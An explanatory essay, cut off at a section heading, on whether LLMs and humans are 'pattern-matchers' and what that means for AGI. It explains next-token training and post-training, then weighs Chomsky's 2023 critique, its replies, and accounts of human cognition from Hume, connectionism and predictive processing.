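# Is human thinking more than pattern-matching, and how far away is artificial general intelligence?

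## What pattern-matching means and how language models are trained

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text one piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since they came into general use, scientists, philosophers and journalists have disagreed about what the models do when they answer a question, and whether people do something similar when they think. The disagreement also affects forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here an AI system that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks.

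The argument most people encounter is that humans infer causes from limited evidence, explain what they see and judge right from wrong, while a language model only continues patterns it found in text. On this view, the model lacks whatever makes thought general, so AGI must be far off. The linguist Noam Chomsky and two colleagues made a version of this argument in a widely read 2023 newspaper essay. Tyler Austin Harper made another in The Atlantic in June 2025, writing that models produce text "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses". The journalist Kelsey Piper quotes and criticizes that line in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in The Argument.

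Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) give a more careful version in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* They discuss abduction, the inference from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it, as when someone comes home to a wet lawn and supposes that it rained. When asked why a car might not start on a cold morning, a model may list a weak battery and thickened oil, then pick the battery as the most likely cause. They argue that the model is using learned associations to reproduce a form of explanation common in human writing, without inferring anything.

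"Pattern-matching" carries most of the weight in these arguments, and people use the phrase for at least three different things.

### Lookup, similarity and learned rules

One way to add two whole numbers is to look up their sum in a table. A table covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. It gives the answer to 47 + 36 immediately but has no entry for 100 + 1. A table for all numbers of up to ten digits would need 10<sup>20</sup> entries.

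Another way is to store some worked sums and estimate the answer to a new one from the most similar of them. If the stored sums include 45 + 35 = 80 and 50 + 40 = 90, this method gives an answer between 80 and 90 for 47 + 36, perhaps 82 or 84. The right answer is 83, so the method is useful when an approximate answer is enough. It goes badly wrong for sums far from the stored ones. If the largest stored sum is 99 + 99 = 198, a simple version will give a number near 198 for 4,700 + 3,600.

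Then there is the school procedure. Line up the digits, add the rightmost pair, write down the last digit, carry if necessary, move left. Someone who knows the 100 sums of two single digits and how to carry can add numbers of any length. A child learns this from instruction and examples, and the rule then covers sums that no teacher ever set. (It also has a small lookup table inside it, so the meanings mix in practice.)

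Psychologists have argued for decades over the border between similarity and rules. *Similarity and rules* (Hahn and Chater, 1998) places the difference in how a mind matches stored information to a new item, so both are kinds of matching. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) gives working definitions, in which a decision by rule uses the few features that fix the category, while a decision by similarity compares the new case with remembered examples on many or all of their features. The study found both in transformers, the type of network behind nearly all LLMs. Transformers tended to use rules when they drew on what training had stored in their weights, and similarity when they drew on examples in their input. Large models already trained on language relied more on rules even when they drew on examples in their input.

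So how strong the claim that a system does "only pattern-matching" is depends on what "pattern-matching" means. If it means lookup, the claim is strong and implies that no system built that way could become general, because new cases keep arriving and a lookup system cannot answer them. If it means similarity, the claim is still substantial, and one can test it by moving away from familiar cases and measuring how performance falls. If it includes applying learned rules, the claim is nearly empty, because it also covers a person adding two numbers on paper, and it implies nothing about the distance to AGI.

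Many people think chatbots look up their answers. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) describes a survey of Americans in which 45% thought that a chatbot finds the exact answer in a database and 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses. Only 28% chose the option about guessing which words come next.

Looking up stored text poorly explains what current models can do. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most of the content words in a sports report with nonsense strings. They did this on the day the report was published, too late for it to be in any training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs" back into 88 receptions for 884 yards. It also recovered the one-year, $12 million contract, but named the wrong football teams. The model had no stored copy of the report to retrieve, though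 it may have relied on a very flexible kind of similarity to other football reports.

A network can learn an actual rule for addition. The researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs a public contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two numbers of up to ten digits, writing the answer one token at a time as a language model does. The best entry that learned its weights from data has 62 of them, and it got all 10,000 held-out test sums right. It could not have memorized the answers, because 62 weights at 32 bits each hold about 250 bytes, too little to store even a table of sums up to 99 + 99. The contest does not test eleven-digit numbers, so the result doesn't show whether the network could add them.

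Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, tested whether networks trained on short numbers could add much longer ones. They trained small networks on 250 worked additions of decimal numbers with at most three digits. Each example showed what an expert program read, wrote and did next on a grid, but not the program's internal state. The networks then added 5,000-digit numbers, the longest tested, without a wrong step. The team also extracted explicit rule tables from trained networks and proved that these tables carry out the school procedure exactly. These networks were not language models. Papazov and colleagues report that transformers trained on arithmetic, even with many special tricks, can handle numbers only two to seven times as long as those in their training. The results show that a network can learn a rule from examples, but separate evidence is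 needed to establish which rules a given language model has learned and how far they extend.

### Next-token prediction

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of an LLM's training, repeats one exercise on an enormous scale. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In an example from *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a model continues a phrase ending in "process of knowledge" with six tokens: "acquisition", a comma, "justification", another comma, "and", and "understanding". The set of possible tokens is fixed in advance. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of models released in November 2026 with their data and code. Most of these models have a set of 250,624 possible tokens.

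Given a stretch of text, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary being the next one, and these probabilities add up to 1. The training program then calculates a penalty, called the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next in the text.

Suppose the text so far is "Seven plus five is" and the next word is "twelve". To keep the example small, assume there are only four possible next tokens.

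| Possible next token | Probability before | Probability after one adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| twelve | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| eleven | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| two | 0.15 | 0.135 |
| blue | 0.05 | 0.045 |

With natural logarithms, the loss before the adjustment is −ln 0.50 = 0.69. Calculus gives the direction to change each weight in the network to reduce the loss, and the program moves all the weights a little in those directions. "Twelve" now gets a probability of 0.55, and the loss falls to 0.60. (Real steps are usually far smaller, and each one averages over very many tokens.) If the network had given "twelve" a probability of 0.01, the loss would have been 4.6, because the loss is largest when nearly all the probability goes to wrong tokens.

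Over a whole text the losses add up, in the form that *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) sets out:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k} \log p_\theta(x_k \mid x_{<k})$$

Here $x_k$ is the token at position $k$, $x_{<k}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ is the weights. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a low total means the model assigned a high probability to the whole text.

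The formula doesn't measure whether the training text is true. If the text had read "Seven plus five is eleven", the same procedure would have adjusted the weights to make "eleven" more likely. Similarly, anything inside the network that raises the probability of the next token in the text lowers the loss, whether it is a memorised phrase or a way of adding.

A language model cannot predict text well by memorising phrases alone. A vocabulary of 250,624 tokens allows about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> strings of four tokens, and the largest *K2-Horizon* model was pretrained on 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens. Most of those strings are gibberish, but almost any sensible paragraph is also new, and a network needs some way to generalise to give it a good probability.

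Generating text is a separate process from training, as *next token prediction is a misleading term* points out. The weights stay fixed during generation. The model receives the text so far and returns a probability for each possible next token. A program draws one token from these probabilities (or takes the most likely one), appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

Pretraining produces a base model, which makes a bad assistant. When Piper gave "who was the president in 1880" to GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, it continued the sentence instead of answering, inventing details in the style of a history textbook about a president who resigned under fire. A larger base model would get more facts right, but it too would treat the question as text to continue.

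### What follows pretraining

Developers then train the base model further, in stages that vary in order and size. After pretraining on 15.1 trillion tokens, the *K2-Horizon* flagship trained on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, with the same objective and much longer documents. The text at this stage already included records of AI agents at work.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations still trains the model to predict the next token, but on different text. The model learns to predict good responses to requests, and so learns to give them. Many demonstrations now include written reasoning steps before the answer. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 2.3 million such demonstrations for Olmo 3, an openly documented family of models, all written by two other AI models. A further stage uses about 200,000 pairs of responses, one better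 and one worse, to shift the model's probabilities towards the better one.

Reinforcement learning breaks with the exercise. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, take a competition problem as one of their test cases: how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0? The model writes out many attempts, token by token. A checking program gives 1 to each attempt that ends in 117 and 0 to every other, and training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable. The objective is

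$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{c}\,r(x,y) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to problem $x$, $c$ sets how much the reward counts, and the second term is a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from. Nobody supplies a text to match. An odd route to 117 earns as much as an elegant one.

Written reasoning matters because each token a model writes becomes part of what it reads for the next. A model that writes down its carries doesn't have to produce a long sum all at once. Floridi and colleagues regard such steps as an imitation of how people show their working, which happens to accompany correct answers in the training text. That fairly describes what a prompt like "let's think step by step" does to a model that has only been pretrained. It fits less well once training has rewarded the steps for leading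 to correct answers, whether or not they resemble a person's working.

Tools bring other programs into the loop. The model writes a search query or a piece of code, another program runs it, and the result comes back as more tokens. In *K2-Horizon*, the developers trained separate versions of the flagship model, one for each of five domains, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. Each version acted in a setting such as a search engine, a simulated user or a sealed-off computer, and a verifier scored the outcome. The developers then merged the five versions into one model. A model with tools can use a calculator for a long sum, so a correct answer may not show whether the network itself can add.

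One reader of Piper's article objected that every LLM is a next-token predictor at every stage, and that almost all its information is in the base model. Piper holds that almost all the intelligent behaviour comes from later training. Both overstate their case, but the reader is right that models produce their output one token at a time. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes Olmo 3 generating its attempts this way even during reinforcement learning. Pretraining also takes most of the computing and, according to the *K2-Horizon* team, supplies most of the knowledge.

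Clay and colleagues tested how later training depends on the base model. They first rewarded models only for producing the exact words of a particular film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, but a smaller one that started at about 0.5% never did. When they gave partial credit for coming close, however, reinforcement learning could teach behaviour that the base model had almost no chance of producing. The task is artificially simple, but the result counts against the idea that later training can only rearrange what the base model can already do.

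The word "predictor" no longer fits a language model after reinforcement learning. In a base model, a token's probability of 0.9 is a forecast of how the text will continue. After reinforcement learning there is no text to forecast, and 0.9 is the chance that the model will produce that token. "Next-token generator" would be accurate for a 2026 system, and it leaves open how the system arrives at the token.

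### Task, mechanism and behaviour

It is easy to confuse the task a model was trained on, the mechanism that training produced inside it, and the behaviour it shows. The blogger Scott Alexander bases his argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* on distinguishing them. He points out that evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a mathematics problem is not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, training a network to predict can shape it without making its internal steps guesses based on word frequencies.

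The adding networks are a clear example. Papazov and colleagues trained them to predict the expert's next action, a task similar to predicting the next token, and the networks learned an exact algorithm. Language models also learn internal features that do not help predict the token immediately ahead. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) identifies three ways training can produce such features. One is "precaching", which is possible because a transformer can reuse earlier computations at later places in a text. Training can therefore favour computations that only help with later tokens.

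This weakens the inference from task to mechanism, on which Floridi and colleagues rely heavily. They describe training on correlations and sampling from probabilities, and conclude that the process involves no inference of the human kind. Yet a network can learn from correlations, output probabilities, and still carry out a rule in between. Their other evidence, chiefly reports of models that fail when someone slightly alters a puzzle, bears more directly on the mechanism. Alexander thinks that the inside of a model probably looks like a world model, an inner representation that keeps the structure of a situation and can be used to work out what would happen in it. Separating the levels shows only that this is possible. Researchers would have to look inside the model to find out whether it is true, as they have done for networks that add.

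Behaviour on familiar problems is also an unreliable guide to the method behind it. The table, the neighbour method with enough stored cases and the school procedure all answer 23 + 45 with 68, and a thousand more sums of that size would not tell them apart. But the table fails on 100 + 1, and the neighbour method fails on numbers far longer than any in the examples.

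## The view that people explain while machines only predict

*The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023) argues that people explain while machines only predict. The New York Times published the essay on 8 March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT came out. Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts are linguists, and Jeffrey Watumull directs AI work at a technology company. One of their illustrations is the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", on which a method based on similarity should fail. They thought a language model might well misread it because it looks like other sentences that work differently.

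### The argument of the essay

Chomsky and colleagues describe the human mind as an efficient system that works with small amounts of information and looks for explanations instead of correlations. Their main example is a child learning a first language. The child hears a modest amount of speech and, without deliberate effort, builds a grammar that covers sentences it has never heard. They attribute this to an innate "universal grammar" that limits the languages a child can learn.

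They illustrate explanation with an apple. Someone who lets go of it and says "The apple falls" is giving a description. "The apple will fall if I open my hand" would have been a prediction. An explanation, which they call thinking, adds a cause and a claim about what would have happened otherwise: any such object would fall because of gravity, and without gravity the apple would not have fallen.

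The apple example is stronger than it looks, because it shows how an explanation can help someone predict what they have never observed. On Earth an apple drops 4.9 metres in the first second, and records of falls on Earth alone give no reason to expect anything else on the Moon. But someone who attributes the fall to gravity, and knows that the Moon's gravity is a sixth as strong, expects a drop of about 0.8 metres there without having seen one.

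The essay also cites the philosopher Karl Popper's view that scientists look for powerful and improbable theories rather than highly probable ones. "The apple will fall" is more probable than "the apple will fall 4.9 metres in the first second", because the second can't be true unless the first is. But the second gives more information and could be wrong in more ways. Einstein's theory that mass bends space-time sounds far less likely than Aristotle's view that the ground is an apple's natural place, but it is the one that explains the fall. Chomsky and colleagues conclude that producing probable outputs is the wrong goal for a program.

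Their last charge is that such programs cannot tell the possible from the impossible. A program can learn that the earth is flat as well as that it is round, and it can learn languages that no human could acquire. Put in order, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand something is to be able to explain it, which includes knowing what could not have happened and what would have happened if things had been different.
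2. People can find explanations from little data because the human mind considers only some of the possible ones.
3. A machine-learning program picks up which things go together and produces what is probable. It contains no account of causes.
4. It also lacks the mind's built-in limits, so it learns the impossible as easily as the possible.
5. Such a program will therefore go wrong where the right answer depends on an explanation, however fluent it is elsewhere.
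6. General intelligence requires explanation.

So programs of this kind will not become generally intelligent, whatever quantity of data they get.

This conclusion is about a method of building AI. The essay says the day when machines surpass human minds in every respect "may come", but that it can't come while programs like ChatGPT dominate the field.

The appeal to Popper supports premise 3 less than the essay suggests. Popper was writing about the probability that a theory is true, whereas a network's loss in pretraining depends on the probability it gives to the text that people actually wrote. Training therefore favours specific, risky guesses when they are correct. For example, if a physics book gives the fall as 4.9 metres, a network that puts 0.9 of its probability on that figure has a far lower loss than one that spreads its probability evenly over a hundred distances.

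Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky’s approach to language*, goes further and argues that fitting a model to data can amount to choosing between theories. He imagines a physicist who does not know whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance. The physicist writes one formula that contains both possibilities,

$$F(r,\alpha) = \alpha\cdot\frac{1}{r} + (1-\alpha)\cdot\frac{1}{r^2}$$

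and adjusts α until the formula fits the measurements. If α comes out near 0, the inverse-square law has won. A large network, Piantadosi says, can represent an enormous number of possible theories, and training searches among them. To the complaint that this never tells us *why* the winning theory holds, he answers that Newton's laws don't explain why those are the laws either.

That is a fair reply about Newton, but the physicist in the example thought of the inverse-square law before fitting any data, and thinking of it was arguably the hard part.

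### Beliefs that run ahead of the data

*Theory Is All You Need* (Felin and Holweg, 2024) is mainly about where new theories come from. Felin and Holweg argue that people form beliefs that existing data fail to support or even contradict, and then act on the world to produce data that would show whether those beliefs are right. They call this mismatch between data and belief a "data-belief asymmetry". On their account, a language model has only past text to work from. They describe it as "translation generalized", a technology for turning one way of saying something into another.

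They ask the reader to imagine a language model in 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, trained on everything people had written by then. Asked whether the earth goes round the sun, it would draw on Aristotle, Ptolemy and centuries of textbooks, which vastly outnumber the few works that say it does, and it would call Galileo deluded. It would also be more likely to endorse the astrology of Tycho Brahe, a respected astronomer, because such a model treats a claim as true if people make it often.

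Powered flight is their extended example. By the 1890s there was plenty of evidence that heavier-than-air flight would not work. The eminent British physicist Lord Kelvin wrote in 1896 that he had no faith in any flight except ballooning. The glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal died after a crash that year. Samuel Langley's publicly funded aircraft fell into the Potomac River in October 1903, and again in December. Anyone extrapolating from that record would have forecast another failure.

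The Wright brothers' belief that flight was possible guided their work. Felin and Holweg emphasise that the brothers began by formulating the right problems, which were lift, propulsion and steering, and used them to work out which data and experiments they needed. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated from published figures, they built a wind tunnel and tested some 200 small wing shapes, obtaining measurements that had not existed before. The brothers flew on 17 December 1903, nine days after Langley's second crash.

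If the data that settle a question exist only because someone's theory led them to produce those data, a system that only absorbs existing data could not have settled it. This is the article's best argument. The one about Galileo is weaker, because most educated people in 1633 who had read the same books as the imaginary model also rejected his view. Galileo had a telescope, which the model lacks. The thought experiment therefore shows that reading alone is a poor way for either people or machines to overturn a consensus.

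The idea that truth is just frequency also fits a base model better than one trained further by reinforcement learning, because that training can reward a correct answer even if people have rarely written it down.

The Wright brothers had some evidence that flight was possible, since birds fly and Lilienthal had made many successful glides before his fatal crash. People have held equally bold beliefs about perpetual motion. The brothers' belief was productive because they tested it and changed their designs when the numbers came out wrong. A language model with tools can also test ideas and revise them on a small scale. Whether it can formulate a problem as fruitful as theirs is a harder question, and Felin and Holweg regard formulating problems as a higher form of intelligence than solving them. They limit their claim to past and current AI and allow that future systems might reproduce the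 human abilities they describe.

### Building models and making guesses

The cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman had already drawn this contrast in more technical terms in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), which distinguishes learning as pattern recognition from learning as model-building. Pattern recognition means learning which outputs go with which inputs. Model-building means working out what objects there are, how they affect each other and what other agents want, then using the same model to predict, explain, imagine and plan.

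"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" gives the example of the video game Frostbite, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. A well-known game-playing network trained on about 924 hours of play but got less than a tenth of the score of a human who had practiced for roughly two hours. Improved versions came close to the human score but needed just as much practice as the first network. A person who has learned the game can also take on a new goal at once, such as getting the lowest possible score or finishing each level at the last moment, while the network would have needed retraining.

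Unlike that network, which was not a language model, a current chatbot accepts a new goal in plain English with no retraining, so the contrast in flexibility no longer holds in that simple form. But following an instruction doesn't show that a system has a causal model of the game, which is what Lake and colleagues thought mattered. Infants have some grasp of physical objects and other minds very early in life, and they advised engineers to give machines the same start, possibly in combination with neural networks.

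In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson argues that machines lack abduction, the guessing at explanations that people do all the time. He says that older AI programs relied on deduction and machine learning relies on induction from examples, and that neither can supply these guesses. In the earlier wet lawn example, deduction can't establish that it rained, since a sprinkler would wet the lawn too. Induction from earlier wet lawns gives the usual cause, but when a water main has burst for the first time, somebody has to think of that possibility. Larson claims that nobody knows how to program this ability in general, and that more data will not solve the problem.

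Language models suggest explanations like the water main when asked, much as they list causes for a car that won't start. Larson's defenders can answer that these explanations were already in the training text. So the real test of his view is whether models can suggest explanations that nobody has written down.

### Whether machines are ruled out in principle

These writers disagree about what machines lack, and which of them is right matters for AGI. If machines lack an innate grammar that human genes and brains implement, a program could presumably include one too. The same goes for causal models, which Lake and colleagues wanted engineers to build. Larson's claim that no one has a method for abduction is about present knowledge. All of these views are compatible with AGI arriving by some other route, and none provides an estimate of how long that would take.

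Only one version of the view would exclude computers altogether. The philosopher J. R. Lucas published it in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). It starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent system F of axioms and mechanical rules that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G about numbers that is true exactly when F cannot prove G. Since F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true. A mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true. Since any computer program for proving theorems corresponds to some such F, Lucas concluded that no program is equivalent to the mathematician's mind. Penrose inferred that human insight depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate.

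The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already given in 1960, is that the mathematician has established only a conditional:

$$\mathrm{Con}(F) \rightarrow G$$

That is, *if* F is consistent, then G is true. For the systems in question, F can prove this conditional too. To assert G outright, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to describe all of the mathematician's reasoning. It would be far too complicated to examine in full, and people sometimes contradict themselves, so there is no reason to think the mathematician could know that F is consistent. Penrose defended the argument at length in a later book, without persuading most logicians. I would not put much weight on it, and the rest of the case for human explanation does not depend on it.

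### What models do with the stubborn sentence

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered the essay within days. Aaronson, in *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, disclosed that he was on leave from his university to work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He complained that Chomsky never checked whether ChatGPT misreads the sentence. To the objection that a model could learn false facts or odd grammars from bad data, he asked how it could be otherwise. He granted that models do not learn as people do, but thought they had shed light on one part of human language ability, the part that predicts. (He also blamed ChatGPT's refusal to take moral stands on OpenAI's training choices.)

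In *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, the psychologist Gary Marcus objected to Aaronson's tone and said that Aaronson had misdescribed Chomsky's position. Marcus is a prominent critic of language models, but he agreed that the material on apples and gravity in Chomsky's essay was anecdotal.

A reader of Aaronson's blog made a more basic objection, that the essay is about the system's capacities and not its output. ChatGPT, the reader said, only seems to interpret sentences. Aaronson replied that in that case it only seems to write working code, and will only seem to change civilisation. The reader has a point, since more than one kind of process can produce correct output. But Chomsky and colleagues also make a claim about output when they say that the differences between minds and programs place "significant limitations on what these programs can do". Their example of the "stubborn" sentence makes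 that claim specific enough to check.

In "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", John is the one who would do the talking. In "John is too stubborn to talk to", John is too stubborn for other people to talk to him. A program that works by analogy might miss this difference. Removing "an apple" from "John ate an apple" leaves "John ate", which means that he ate something. By the same pattern, "John is too stubborn to talk to" would mean that John is too stubborn to talk to someone.

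ChatGPT did not make this mistake when people tested it. On the day the essay appeared, a commenter in *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023), a discussion on the forum MetaFilter, asked it what the phrase meant. It answered that John is unwilling to listen to others or change his mind, which makes him difficult to communicate with. Aaronson tested something slightly different and found that ChatGPT could use context to decide whether the words were a whole sentence or a fragment with the last word missing. Piantadosi also wrote that the models of the time handled both the sentence and counterfactual reasoning correctly.

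None of these was a controlled test. The word "stubborn" makes the right reading much easier to guess, because stubborn people are known for being hard to talk to. Linguists have also discussed this sentence since the 1980s, so explanations of it were probably in the training data. A better test would use new pairs of sentences in which the vocabulary doesn't help, such as "Mira is too far away to recognise" and "Mira is too far away to recognise Tom". The first means that nobody can recognise Mira, and the second means that Mira can't recognise Tom.

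More systematic studies have tested models on related constructions, and the early results gave the essay some support. *The Curious Case of Control* (2022) tested whether models could identify who leaves in sentences like "Cole told Joe to leave" (Joe) and "Cole promised Joe to leave" (Cole). Most of the models tended to pick the first person named in both. Children between five and ten often make the opposite mistake and pick the second. Children also have trouble with sentences similar to the stubborn one. *A Theory of Language Learning* (2021) cites work by the linguist Carol Chomsky showing that children as old as ten may take "Donald is hard to see" to mean that Donald is doing the seeing. A model that made this error could still have a grammar, as the children who make it do.

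Later models do better. Johnsen (2025) had models including GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 rate how acceptable sentences were. Some contained "parasitic gaps", as in "Which letter did Ana burn without opening?", where "which letter" is the object of both "burn" and "opening". ("Ana burned the letter without opening" is bad English.) Others were questions formed by moving a verb. To turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" rather than the first, which requires identifying the whole subject. Johnsen found that the models reliably separated good sentences from bad ones in both constructions.

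The essay said that these programs "cannot explain the rules of English syntax", and this claim can now be tested too. In *Large linguistic models* (2023, updated in 2025), Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes asked four models to analyse sentences written for the study, so that no analysis of them could be in the training data. One was "Eliza wanted her cast out", which can mean that Eliza wanted a plaster cast removed or that she wanted some woman expelled. All four models recognised that the sentence was ambiguous, but only OpenAI's o1 drew tree diagrams that correctly showed the two structures. Graduate students in linguistics graded the answers, and across the study o1 did far better than GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. It was also the only one of the four trained to reason at length before answering.

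Other linguists remain unconvinced. In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), including Marcus, tested o3-mini-high, a small reasoning model from early 2025. The model passed some tests that can be solved with surface statistics alone, but it failed to generalise basic rules for how phrases combine. The result shows that a model, at least one of that size and date, can handle many difficult constructions and still lack a general command of the rules.

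These results weaken premise 5 the most. The essay said only that programs "may well" misread the sentence, so a few correct readings don't strictly refute the premise, but they do undercut the essay's own example of what goes wrong without an explanation. Premise 4 is also doubtful as stated, because *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) found that a small model learned natural language more easily than impossible versions of it.

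Premise 3 is harder to judge. The models may have learned something that works like a grammar, or similarity to a very large number of sentences may be a much better guide than similarity to "John ate". We can't tell which from the answers alone. Premise 2 still stands as a claim about people, and even Piantadosi concedes that language models train on at least a few thousand times as much language as a child hears. Premises 1 and 6 are unaffected, since we can't learn how much people's own thinking relies on explanations by asking a chatbot about John.

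## The view that human thinking is itself pattern-matching

Chomsky and his colleagues asked whether machines explain things, and assumed that people do. Others had already questioned that assumption, arguing that most human thinking consists of recognising a situation as similar to earlier ones and responding accordingly, and that step-by-step reasoning is a small and late addition. If they are right, calling a language model a pattern-matcher doesn't distinguish it from the person using it.

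### Habit

In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume asks why people who have always felt heat near flames expect the next flame to be hot. They cannot see a power to heat in the flame, and he thinks no argument can lead them from past flames to a conclusion about the next one.

To support his claim that habit produces our expectations, Hume contrasts inference from experience with geometry. Someone who reasons correctly about one circle would reach the same conclusions after examining every circle in the universe. But nobody who had seen only one moving object push another could infer that all objects behave this way. People need many cases, even though the thousandth is no different from the first. If reason made the inference, he argues, one case would be enough. He concludes that the expectation comes from repetition: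 "All inferences from experience, therefore, are effects of custom, not of reasoning."

On Hume's account, even the belief that gravity will pull on an apple tomorrow as it did today rests on habit. His claim covers only matters of fact, though, and leaves geometry to reason. It also doesn't explain how a mind handles a new case that resembles many old ones in conflicting ways.

### How weak constraints settle on one reading

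In the 1980s a group of psychologists and computer scientists proposed a mechanism for that. Their approach, connectionism, models thought with networks of simple units that excite and inhibit one another. *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, begins with tasks in which many unreliable clues together determine the answer. For example, "I saw the sheep grazing in the field" and "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York" have the same form. But readers know that sheep graze and canyons don't fly, so they understand that the sheep were grazing and the speaker was flying.

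Reading damaged print works in a similar way. Suppose ink has blotted a three-letter word so that the first letter could be R or K, the second E or F, and the third D or B. RED is the only common word among the eight possible strings, so a reader sees it at once, even though all three letters are uncertain and each depends on the others. A network can do this because every possibility has its own unit and all the units start out partly active. The units for R, E and D support the unit for the word RED, which supports them in return, while R inhibits K and E inhibits F. After a few rounds, the network settles with R, E and D active.

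Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas show readers a word too blurred to read on its own, then show the same word within a larger blurred text, where it becomes legible.

Rumelhart and colleagues (1986), in *Schemata and Sequential Thought*, describe settling as a climb towards the interpretation with the highest "goodness-of-fit". In a simple form this is

$$G = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,a_i a_j + \sum_i b_i a_i$$

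where $a_i$ is the activity of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between two units, and $b_i$ is whatever else counts for or against unit $i$. One of their networks represents rooms, with a unit for each feature. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in an office the units for "window" and "drapes" each have $b = -2$, and that the connection between them is +3. With both off, G is 0. With one on it is −2, and with both on it is −2 − 2 + 3 = −1. The network therefore imagines an office with neither, but if someone fixes the window as present, adding drapes improves the fit.

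When the researchers fixed "bed" and "sofa" as present, the network filled in an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace and made the room large. They describe the result as a large, fancy bedroom. The network stored only connections between features and had no rule for such rooms.

On this account, settling takes a few tenths of a second, and a train of thought is a series of settled states. Rumelhart and colleagues also propose a second network that predicts how the world would change after an action. If its predictions replace input from the senses, the system can try out an action in imagination. This second network is effectively a world model, so connectionists can accept that people have world models, which they take to consist of learned connections.

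Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) suggests that rule-following is a higher-level description of many soft constraints acting at once. By contrast, Thomas and McClelland recount in a handbook chapter on connectionism that other theorists dismissed connectionist networks as a mere implementation of existing theories of thought. These critics have a point if a network of neurons does carry out a rule, because the rule is still the better explanation of the person's answer.

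In *Patterns, Thinking, and Cognition* (1987), the political scientist Howard Margolis applies the idea to judgment and the history of science. He argues that thinking is pattern recognition and that the process is "intrinsically a-logical". A few cues are enough to make a person "jump" to a whole pattern, which is how people find the hidden man in a puzzle picture and how they fall for illusions. He describes seven steps in the evolution of these abilities: simple feedback (a moth flying to a light), pattern recognition, learning, choice, judgment, reasoning in language, and calculation. He places logic and mathematics at the last step and argues that they grew out of pattern recognition.

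### The brain as a prediction machine

The current version of the view in neuroscience is predictive processing, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed mathematically and the philosopher Andy Clark brought to a wide audience with a 2013 article. They hold that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. Higher areas send predictions down to lower ones, which send back the difference between prediction and input. The brain then revises its estimates to reduce these errors.

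Errors count for more when the input is reliable. In the simplest case,

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{expected} + k\,(\text{observed} - \text{expected})$$

where $k$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the reliability of the observation. Suppose someone expects a step to be 18 centimetres high and it looks more like 22. In good light $k$ might be 0.75, which gives an estimate of 21. In near-darkness it might be 0.25, and the estimate is 19.

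A person can also reduce the error by acting, for instance by feeling for the step with a foot. Friston's "free-energy principle" extends this to everything an organism does. It says that living things keep down an upper limit on surprise. Surprise here has the same form as the loss in a language model's pretraining, with sensory input in place of the next token. (Some researchers have looked for next-word prediction in the brain directly.)

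This resemblance supports the idea that thinking is largely prediction. It gives less support to the idea that thinking is only similarity-matching, because in Clark and Friston's theory the brain predicts its input by modelling the input's hidden causes, and it can use the body to test that model. The evidence for their theory is also stronger for perception than for abstract thought.

### Recovering meaning from nonsense

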